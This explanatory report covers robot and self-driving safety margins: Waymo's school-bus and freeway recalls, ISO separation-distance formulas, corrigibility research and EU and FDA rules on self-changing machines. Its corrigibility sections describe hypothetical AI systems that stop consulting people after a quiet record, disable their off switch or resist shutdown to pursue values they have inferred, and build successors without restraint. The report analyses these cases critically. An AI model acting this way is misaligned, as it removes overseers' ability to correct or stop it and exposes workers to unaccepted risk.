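Another Waymo manager, David Margines, had already argued that assertive driving is safer because other road users find it easier to predict. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported his view but noted that its journalists had not seen the data behind it. The argument is reasonable for a car that hesitates at a junction where everyone expects it to go, but less convincing for one that sets off as soon as a pedestrian has cleared its bonnet, as one man described to Bindley. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, but California law did not then let them ticket a driverless car.

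Waymo defended its cars by reporting that they had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers. Its fleet had driven 100 million miles without anyone at the wheel, so this is much stronger evidence than Tesla's lack of reported crashes. However, the overall figure combines miles driven in the old, cautious style with miles driven in the new one. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025. At that rate, another 100 million miles would take almost a year, so a rise in crashes after a software change could stay hidden in the total for months.

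### Taxis that passed school buses

In September 2025 Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. American states require drivers to stop for these buses because children may be crossing the road. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes made a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on, as if it were in the bus's way.

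Waymo had changed an estimate outside the school-bus rule, and the new estimate led the cars to prioritize keeping out of the way over staying still. The filing doesn't describe any change to the rule itself, so an inspector who compared only the rule before and after the update could have missed the loosening.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after one of Waymo's cars passed a school bus in Georgia. The agency reasoned that a fleet covering so many miles had probably done the same thing before. By then Waymo's engineers had noticed a rise in such events and were looking for the cause. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. With no collisions in 12 passes, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one ends in a collision is 22%.

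The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses and asked the company not to operate during student pickup and drop-off. On 24 November, Topka (2025) emailed Waymo on NHTSA's behalf to ask whether it would comply (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall in December but refused to suspend service around schools because it believed the correction was sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

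That did not end the incidents. One morning in January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", so the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), records that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Nobody was hurt.

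In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one recall concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo counted 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California's motor-vehicle department called the cars an imminent hazard because people were working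 in some of those lanes, and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide.

Nobody has shown that the effort to make Waymo's cars more assertive caused any of these faults, and the school-bus filing doesn't mention it. A connection is plausible for the buses, because the fault involved a feature meant to keep the car from holding up other traffic. But the feature existed before the fault, and a wrong prediction could have had the same effect in a less assertive car. The cases are better evidence of how regulators treat a record without injuries. With both Tesla and Waymo, American authorities acted on broken rules and near misses without waiting for a crash.

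### The protective distance for robots

Robots that share a workspace with people must follow a more detailed calculation. The consultancy IBF Solutions lists three ways for robots and people to work together. In hand-guided control, a person leads the robot by hand. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people but not hard enough to injure them. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches anyone.

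ISO first set out the rules for separation monitoring in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices*. It then included them in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the distance formulas are now in a normative annex, so a robot cell must follow them to meet the standard.

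The warehouse robot's formula is a shorter version of the one in the specification:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, T_r and T_s are the reaction and stopping times, and S_s is the braking distance. Three allowances, C, Z_d and Z_r, replace the warehouse robot's single one. C covers a body part, such as an outstretched arm, that passes the sensor's detection point before the sensor registers it. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

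Take a robot arm that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in a further 0.3 s.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the robot | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| Robot moves before it brakes | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Robot brakes | Measured stopping distance | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | Sum | 1.09 m |

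More than half of the total comes from the person's walking speed. Suppose the robot tracks its workers for a few months and learns that they usually approach at 0.8 m/s. Using that speed reduces the first row to 0.32 m and the protective distance to 0.77 m.

The new distance is too short if even one worker hurries. If somebody walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, person and robot together cover 0.89 m before the robot stops, 12 cm more than the space between them. They would collide even if every sensor were perfectly accurate and no allowances were needed.

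A longer log would give the robot a more precise estimate of the average speed, but the average would be no safer to use. If workers approach the arm 200 times a day and hurry once in 1,000 approaches, someone will hurry about once every five working days. Most of these hurried approaches would still end without an injury, because the arm would be moving slowly or in another direction, so the log would still support 0.77 m.

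Engineers sometimes assume a low human speed for other reasons. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people move at no more than 0.8 m/s, given the size of the working space, near an arm that moves at up to 0.3 m/s. Leaving out the arm's own stopping distance, the formula gives a required distance of about 0.33 m, compared with 0.51 m if people move at 1.6 m/s. The paper uses the calculation to illustrate how to tune a controller, and its experiments measured how long the arm spent inside the required distance. People can still reach out quickly in a space that is probably too small for them to walk fast.

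### Inputs the robot may measure

The standards do allow a robot to use a person's real speed, as long as it measures that speed at the time.

| Input | Source of the figure |
|---|---|
| Person's speed | Safety-rated tracking of that person, or 1.6 m/s without it |
| Robot's speed | Safety-rated monitoring, or the robot's maximum speed |
| Reaction time | Fixed from tests of the sensor and controller |
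| Stopping time and distance | Manufacturer's data or tests at the relevant speed and load |
| Allowances | Fixed from the sensor's detection ability and measured errors |

A live measurement of walking speed can rise as soon as somebody walks faster, so unlike a learned average, it protects a worker who is hurrying. The measurement must also be reliable, and a camera good enough for studying where people walk may not be reliable enough to control when a robot stops. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* notes that the new edition ties separation monitoring more explicitly to functional safety, the engineering discipline of making protective functions reliable enough for the harm they prevent.

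Even an accurate live speed can be out of date within half a second. Suppose the sensor measures a worker at 0.8 m/s, and the worker then speeds up by 2 m/s every second. By the time the robot has stopped, 0.4 s later, the worker is walking at 1.6 m/s and has covered 0.48 m instead of the 0.32 m expected at a constant speed. The required distance is therefore 0.93 m rather than 0.77 m.

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual assumption of constant walking speed makes predictions of the distance between person and robot inaccurate and causes needless stops. Their controller also measures the person's acceleration. It predicts how close the two would come if the robot began its worst-case stop now, and limits the robot's motion accordingly. The robot can therefore slow down earlier for someone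 who is speeding up and keep working near someone who is coming to a halt.

### Working closer by slowing down

A robot can also work at 0.77 m without assuming anything new about its workers. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the protective distance in reverse, to find the highest speed at which the robot may move towards a person at the present distance S. If the robot brakes at a steady rate a, and C now stands for all the allowances together, the answer is

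v_max = √(v_h² + (a × T_r)² + 2a × (S − C)) − a × T_r − v_h

The example arm stops from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s, so a is about 3.3 m/s². For a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, its limits are as follows.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards the person |
|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.90 m/s |
| 1.09 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.77 m | 0.61 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.36 m | 0 |

At 0.77 m the arm may therefore move at about 0.6 m/s and still stop in time for somebody walking at 1.6 m/s. Using the learned walking speed would let it keep moving at 1.0 m/s, but people who hurry would lose protection. Someone watching the two robots work at 0.77 m might not notice the difference.

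Power and force limiting lets a robot touch people by limiting the energy of a collision. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* derives the speed limit from the maximum force allowed on a body part, F, and the stiffness of that part, k. The maximum permitted energy is F²/(2k). With a force limit of 140 N and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, it is about 0.39 joules. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kg and the body part 40 kg, the robot may touch it at no more than about 0.31 m/s. A robot cannot learn these force limits from its own work without hurting people, because it would have to exceed the limits to find out where injury begins.

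### Measured gains and control of the settings

The best evidence of how much a smaller protective field increases output still comes from Bajrami and colleagues, who measured a 9% rise in cells where the field could shrink by about 17%.

Parma and colleagues tested their controllers in simulation and on a real robot arm, and compared them with a standard industrial module. Their second controller followed the planned path with 63% less average error than their first, which made larger detours to avoid people. That figure compares two of their own designs, so it doesn't measure improvement over the industrial module. It doesn't measure output either, although a robot that makes fewer detours will usually finish sooner.

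All these methods let the robot vary its speed or path but not the formula that limits them. Part 2 of ISO's 2025 standard, *Robotics*, treats safety parameters, speed limits and minimum separation distances as part of the design of the whole robot cell. The integrator, the company that assembles the robot, sensors and safeguards into a working cell, normally chooses these values during the risk assessment and tests them before handing the cell over. The EU Machinery Regulation adds legal duties for machines that change their own behaviour.

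Most collaborative robots keep these settings behind a password, separate from the program that tells the robot which parts to move. An operator can usually teach the arm a new task but can't shorten its protective distance. The controller also displays a checksum, a short code calculated from the safety settings. If someone entered 0.77 m instead of 1.09 m, the code would no longer match the one in the acceptance record. Bajrami and colleagues kept this separation by letting their camera system recommend a smaller field but not apply it.

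## Whether a confident system still has reason to ask

A system that can change its own margin, unlike Bajrami and colleagues' camera system, will ask first only if its design gives it a reason to. One proposed reason is uncertainty, since a system that isn't sure what people want can learn from their answer. But uneventful operation makes a system more certain, which weakens that reason.

### Corrigibility and the off switch

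A corrigible system accepts correction from people, even when they want to switch it off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who found it difficult to define a goal that would make a system corrigible. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. A robot that scores points only for delivering shelves scores nothing while it is off, so it scores more if nobody can switch it off.

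*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an act but doesn't know U, the act's value to a person. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the robot wants whatever is best for the person.

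Suppose the person knows U and always chooses correctly. The act then goes ahead only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Without asking, the robot gets either the average value of acting, E[U], or 0, whichever is higher. The value of asking is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

A robot's expected gain from letting a person decide whether it acts is never negative, because the person blocks the bad acts and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this gain is above zero whenever the robot thinks the act could be good or bad, even if it is almost sure that the act is good. The result doesn't hold for a robot that treats the use of the off switch as a random event, because the switch then carries no information about the act's value to the person.

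### How a quiet record removes the incentive

Suppose an act is worth +1 with probability p and −10 otherwise. For the warehouse robot, the act might be passing a picker at 1.5 m, with +1 for the time saved and −10 for a collision. Acting alone is worth p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10, which is positive once p is above about 0.91. Asking first is worth p, since the person vetoes the harmful cases. When acting alone looks worthwhile, the value of asking is therefore

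p − (11p − 10) = 10(1 − p)

which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. If each question costs 0.05 in lost time, the robot stops asking when p reaches 0.995. A robot that starts with a uniform prior, and so puts the chance of harm at 1/(n + 2) after n quiet trials, gets there after 198 trials.

| Quiet trials | Estimated chance of harm | Value of asking, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
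| 9 | 9.1% | 0.91 |
| 48 | 2% | 0.20 |
| 98 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 198 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 998 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

Treating the harm as more serious only makes the robot stop asking later. If a collision counts as −1,000, the robot keeps asking for 19,998 trials, or about 100 days if it passes 200 people a day.

The robot stops asking even if its model is wrong. Suppose all 198 trials took place on dry floors, and the chance of harm on a wet floor is 5%. On a wet floor, asking is worth 0.5, ten times what the robot loses by asking, but the robot still values it at 0.05. It averages 0.45 per act by acting alone and would average 0.90 by asking. It also no longer receives the vetoes that could have revealed the mistake, so it has to cause harm to find out. A collision on the next trial would raise its estimate to about 1% and make it ask again, but only until it had completed another 199 trials without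 incident.

A robot that has stopped asking may still accept correction. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, acting alone and disabling the switch are the same choice, but a warehouse robot could approach to 1.5 m without asking and still obey its stop button. Someone would then have to notice the danger in time to press the button, without warning of what the robot was about to do.

### When the person makes mistakes

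The calculation so far assumes that the person never gives a wrong answer. If the person approves harmful acts and vetoes good ones with the same probability e, the value of asking becomes

10(1 − p)(1 − e) − p × e

With e at 1%, the robot stops asking after about 164 quiet trials, and with e at 5%, after about 94. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a similar rule for assistants whose memory an attacker may have altered. When all errors are equally bad, the assistant should ask if its own chance of error exceeds the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answer. People's answers may become less accurate during a quiet period, since those who have approved hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them.

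Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

value of asking = σ² × s − |μ| × P(override)

Here s measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the act's true value, and P(override) is the chance the person reverses the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes certain, σ² shrinks towards zero and only the loss from mistaken overrides remains. Their example is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where fitting a big red off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if the person is fallible, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

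*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that it can be good for a robot to become less obedient. The paper compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants and acts on that. If its model is correct, the best robot of the second kind does at least as well on average as the fully obedient one, and it obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right.

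The advantage depends on the robot's model covering everything the person cares about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than they would have by always obeying. A warehouse robot whose model includes only time and collisions might treat a deaf picker's repeated demands for more room as errors.

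Milli and colleagues also proposed a check for features missing from the robot's model. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order while testing whether its model can fit each order taken alone. If the model often can't, the robot goes on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did no harm to the others. The check can't reveal a missing feature that didn't affect any of the ten orders.

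### A system with nothing left to learn from people

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. This possibility is the basis of an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation to the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*.

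The essay *updated deference* begins with an AI that has three theories of what people value and believes that people act on the correct one. When its programmers try to switch it off, it should infer that the theory it favours is wrong and let them. But it may do better by avoiding the shutdown, watching people until it knows which theory is right, and then pursuing that theory itself. At that point it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist being switched off.

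Making the AI permanently uncertain doesn't help. If it believes that nothing people do could show it which theory is right, it has no reason to defer to them either. It will treat an average of the three theories as a fixed goal and act on that. The objection would no longer hold if designers could guarantee that an AI with all the evidence would end up with the right values, but then they would hardly need corrigibility. *Updated deference* assumes that nobody knows how to guarantee this.

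The objection is most serious for systems that can plan around their own future learning. The robot in the worked example doesn't plan this way. It stops asking after 198 trials. In both cases, the system has reason to consult people only while they can tell it something it doesn't think it already knows.

Some designs therefore don't rely on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the off-switch result presupposes an AI that already tries to serve people, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts changes to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead uses a small set of separate values. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this design as lexicographic, meaning that the values are strictly ranked and no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one. If deference ranks above saving time, 198 quiet trials give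 the system no reason to stop deferring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that training could also make corrigibility stable, by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown.

### Pessimism that survives a good record

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that doesn't try something new just because nothing has gone wrong so far. It weights many models of the world by how well they have predicted events. It keeps the most likely ones, enough to cover perhaps 95% of its total belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. If every plan's worst case is zero reward, it lets a mentor choose. The mentor may be a person or a program already known to be safe.

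Suppose the warehouse robot has never come within 1.5 m of anyone. Alongside the correct model of the warehouse, a second model makes the same predictions until the robot comes that close, then predicts zero reward forever. Both models fit every shift at 2.0 m equally well, so more shifts at that distance can't change the odds between them. As long as the robot keeps the second model in its set, the worst-case reward for approaching to 1.5 m is zero, so it either does something else or defers to the mentor.

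The probability that the agent ever causes such an event before the mentor does is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where β is the share of belief that its models cover, w is the true model's initial weight and c is the twin's weight as a fraction of w. If w is 1% and c is one in 1,000, keeping this probability below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%.

Cohen and Hutter also proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking, too, falls to zero. Even then, it keeps avoiding anything unprecedented.

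The guarantee stops covering an event after a single precedent, so it no longer applies to 1.5 m once the mentor has taken the robot there. Similarly, one accepted flight with damaged O-rings helped NASA to accept the next. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a successor that can require more precedents. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it treats a large loss, −L, as possible. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose, so a good record makes it more cautious. It hands over to a mentor when the value it expects falls to −1. With L at 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover. The larger L is, the more often an event must already have happened before the agent will cause it on its own.

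Both proofs assume that the true world is among those the agent considers, and they protect people only if the mentors are safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only for very simple sets of models, and no computer could run Ebtekar and Cohen's exactly. Neither agent can distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty, so a safe distance of 1.5 m would stay out of bounds until a mentor had tried it. Ebtekar and Cohen add that their agent might build a successor without the same restraint.

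### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A system can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore designed an agent that learns only from a mentor's answers, not from uneventful operation. Before it acts, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor recommended the same action, and it asks for help if the nearest one is too different. It also occasionally asks at random. Such an agent would still ask about its first wet floor after a thousand uneventful shifts on dry ones.

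Plaut and colleagues first proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of occasions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. It has to guess in every kind of situation it hasn't asked about, and over a long run even small risks from wrong guesses add up.

Two assumptions rule out that worst case. The mentor's behaviour must come from a known family of rules simple enough to learn, and advice given in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Under these assumptions, as the planned run gets longer, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero, and so does its total extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor. The share may fall very slowly. For a situation described by n features, the upper limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms,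 that allows 100,000 questions in a million steps with one feature, and about 720,000 with ten.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also do their job well. They defend the assumption about similar situations with the example of X-rays showing spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which would normally carry a similar cancer risk. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the two cases would have to treat them as dissimilar. The agent doesn't need the full description, but it must recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. A robot whose sensors can't detect water would mistake a wet floor for a dry one and carry on without asking for help.

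### Confidence and calibration

A system is well calibrated if harm follows about 0.5% of the acts to which it gives a 0.5% chance of harm. There is a good case for letting such a system stop asking. In the worked example, when the true chance of harm is 0.1%, asking a question causes a loss of 0.05 and prevents an average loss of only 0.01. If the person is a worse judge than the system, their answer may do more harm than good.

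It is hard to establish that the system is calibrated. After 198 trials without harm, the robot estimates a 0.5% chance of harm, but by the rule of three the 95% upper bound is about 1.5%. At that rate, asking would be worth 0.15, three times the penalty for asking. Lowering the bound to 0.5% takes about 600 trials without harm, and the results cover only the conditions in which the trials took place. If the robot's model omits wet floors, consulting that model won't reveal the omission. *Updated deference* similarly argues that an advanced AI would normally regard acting on its latest beliefs as the best policy, however wrong they were.

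Designers could make a system permanently unsure of itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

It makes more sense to let a calibrated system ask less and have someone else check its calibration. One way is to make it ask about a random share of its actions, however confident it is. Suppose that 5% of a robot's approaches are unsafe, that one unsafe approach in 100 injures someone, and that a reviewer can recognise the unsafe ones. The accident log would show an injury about once in 2,000 approaches. Reviewing one approach in ten would reveal an unsafe one about once in 200 approaches, at an average cost of 0.005 per approach. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent also hands over to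 its mentors at random, but less and less often. A minimum rate of random review would keep the check going after the system became confident.

### The people who bear the risk

In the off-switch game, the robot has reason to ask people because they know something it doesn't. A separate argument for asking them would apply even to a robot with perfect knowledge. Knowing that an approach has a 0.1% chance of injuring a picker doesn't determine whether faster deliveries justify that risk. Somebody had to decide that a collision counts as −10 and the time saved as +1, and a better estimate of p can't show that they were right.

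The gain and the harm may also fall on different people. With a 0.1% chance of harm, passing at 1.5 m has a high average value of 0.989. But if the company gets the time saved and the picker gets the injury, the company gains 0.999 on average and the picker loses 0.01. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game has only one person, so this conflict can't arise, and they leave adding a second person to later work.

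When the Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend service around schools, Waymo refused because it trusted its software fix. That reason addressed only how large the risk was. The district could reasonably have objected even if Waymo had been right, because the risk fell on its students.

A surgeon who is certain that a patient would consent still has to ask, because the patient is entitled to decide and may refuse for a reason the surgeon thinks is poor. For the same reason, a robot that has learned its pickers' preferences perfectly still has to ask them rather than act on a prediction of what they would agree to, at least where the possible injury is serious.

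A more practical objection is that nobody can consult every pedestrian a car will pass, and one refusal could block something that benefits thousands. Keeping the present margin also puts people at risk, such as a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind an overcautious car. The people in the aisle may never have agreed to the original 2.0 m margin either. These objections count against giving each person a veto over each act, but they are weaker against letting representatives, such as a regulator or an elected safety committee, set the limit in advance for everyone it affects.

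Within that limit, the robot could correct an estimate, such as its braking figure, without asking again each time, because a sound correction exposes nobody to more risk than the representatives accepted. It would need their agreement to raise its target risk, however accurate its estimates were, or to shift risk onto people who had no part in the decision, such as the lorry drivers in the loading bay.

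## Human sign-off in law and in practice

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will set such limits in advance for most industrial machines sold in Europe. It covers the warehouse robot but not cars or aircraft, which have their own laws. Machines placed on the market before that date remain under a 2006 directive.

### Settings that neither the machine nor its operator may change

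Under Section 1.2.1 of the regulation's Annex III, which covers control systems, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's learning phase. The manufacturer must build the machine to prevent such changes. A controller that displayed a warning and then accepted 1.5 m would not comply if 1.5 m could be hazardous.

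An operator's approval is therefore not enough. The annex defines an operator as anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A warehouse manager or maintenance contractor who typed a new distance into the robot's controller would be adjusting the machine. If the new distance could lead to a hazardous situation, studying the log and signing a form makes no difference. The section also has no exception for a long record without accidents.

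The regulation allows machines to learn. The manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee from the "intended evolution" of a machine's self-evolving behaviour. A manufacturer could therefore sell a robot that adjusts its own distance within limits assessed before the sale. The robot would have to stay within its defined task and movement space, and people would have to be able to correct it at all times.

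The machine must also keep logs of interventions and new versions of its safety software for five years, and self-evolving machines must keep data on their safety decisions for one year. The only stated purpose of these records is to show an authority that the machine complies, when the authority gives reasons for asking. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI brake fails to detect a colleague of the driver. Neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out why it failed. The data should exist under section 1.2.1, but the section gives neither of them a right to see it.

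### Who decides what "could" be hazardous

The annex doesn't specify how likely a hazardous situation must be for a change to count as one that "could" lead to it. It defines a hazard and a risk but not a hazardous situation, and it doesn't name the person who judges whether a change could lead to one. On a strict reading, almost any cut in the robot's distance could lead to one, because somebody might always run. On a looser reading, a cut is acceptable as long as the robot still keeps the distance the standard calculation requires.

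The warehouse robot needs 1.90 m at full speed, so a cut from 2.0 m to 1.95 m passes the looser test but fails the strict one. A cut to 1.5 m with the original braking figure fails both. Cases are hardest when the robot has also re-estimated its braking figure, because the cut is then hazardous only if the new estimate is wrong.

The manufacturer makes this judgement first, in the risk assessment. If machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it too. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) counts six categories of machinery that require outside assessment, two of which concern machine learning. National authorities can intervene after the sale. None of them is present when a robot in service calculates a new distance overnight. Unless the manufacturer has already assessed that distance, the robot makes the judgement itself, which is a good reason to treat any setting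 that nobody has assessed as forbidden.

The regulation gives no technical definition of "self-evolving", as the testing and certification company Intertek (2025) points out. The term might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also models that developers train once and then freeze. Intertek favours the wider reading, though it sells assessments and its view has no legal force. On that reading, a person detector that is frozen after training would need outside assessment even though it can't loosen its safety margins by itself.

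A separate rule covers changes made after the sale. A change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require new guards or protective devices that affect the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Lowering a number in the software can increase the risk without requiring any of these, so it might not count. Section 1.2.1 is therefore the more important protection against a robot that shortens its own distance.

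### What changed in 2026

The European Union has already amended these rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. Until then, AI that performed a safety function in a machine was due to come under the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the Omnibus, those rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

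The Omnibus did not change section 1.2.1. The French organisation EUROGIP, in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), confirms that the regulation still takes effect in January 2027 and that its existing safety requirements apply in full. So for about a year and a half, the law will forbid a robot to make hazardous changes to its settings but will have no AI-specific rules for machinery on matters such as training data.

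Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, want the Commission to act well before the deadline. Until it does, manufacturers may rely on technical standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. Only one of those standards, on quality management, was out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. EUROGIP is less critical. It describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, not removing them, but adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

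The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps determine what counts as high-risk. The definition no longer covers AI used solely for performance optimisation where safety isn't involved. A company might claim this exclusion for a program that shortens a robot's safety distance to save time. But another new paragraph includes any AI whose failure would endanger health or safety, so the program should still count as a safety component.

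### Approving a range in advance

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, Article 43.4 exempts changes that the provider had already determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage published with the Act, adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

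Since the Omnibus, Article 43.4 no longer applies to machinery, and the Commission doesn't have to carry it over. The robot's manufacturer would have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's wording about planned changes and intended evolution. That wording has much the same effect but gives less detail about what the manufacturer must document.

American medical regulation has gone further by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to sell a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change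 control plan*). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024.

Suppose a program scores each brain scan for signs of stroke and alerts a doctor when the score is above 0.50. Its maker wants to raise this threshold to reduce false alarms. This would loosen a safety margin, because the program would also miss more strokes. A plan might permit any threshold up to 0.60, provided tests show the program still detects at least 95% of strokes. By the rule of three, detecting every one of about 60 known strokes at the new threshold would support that figure with 95% confidence. A year without complaints at 0.50 would not support it. The maker would need new approval to use 0.65.

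Most makers of AI-enabled devices did not use such plans, according to a study of devices from 2023 to 2025 by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, reported in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The plans were unfamiliar for most of that time because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024. A plan also requires a company to know, before it sells a device, how it will want to change it.

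Regulators elsewhere may follow, as an international forum of medical-device regulators has finalised principles for adopting these plans, RAPS reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Harder cases are still unsettled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. The law firm Hogan Lovells finds it unclear how assessments under the EU's AI Act fit with those for medical devices when a device keeps learning (*Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*).

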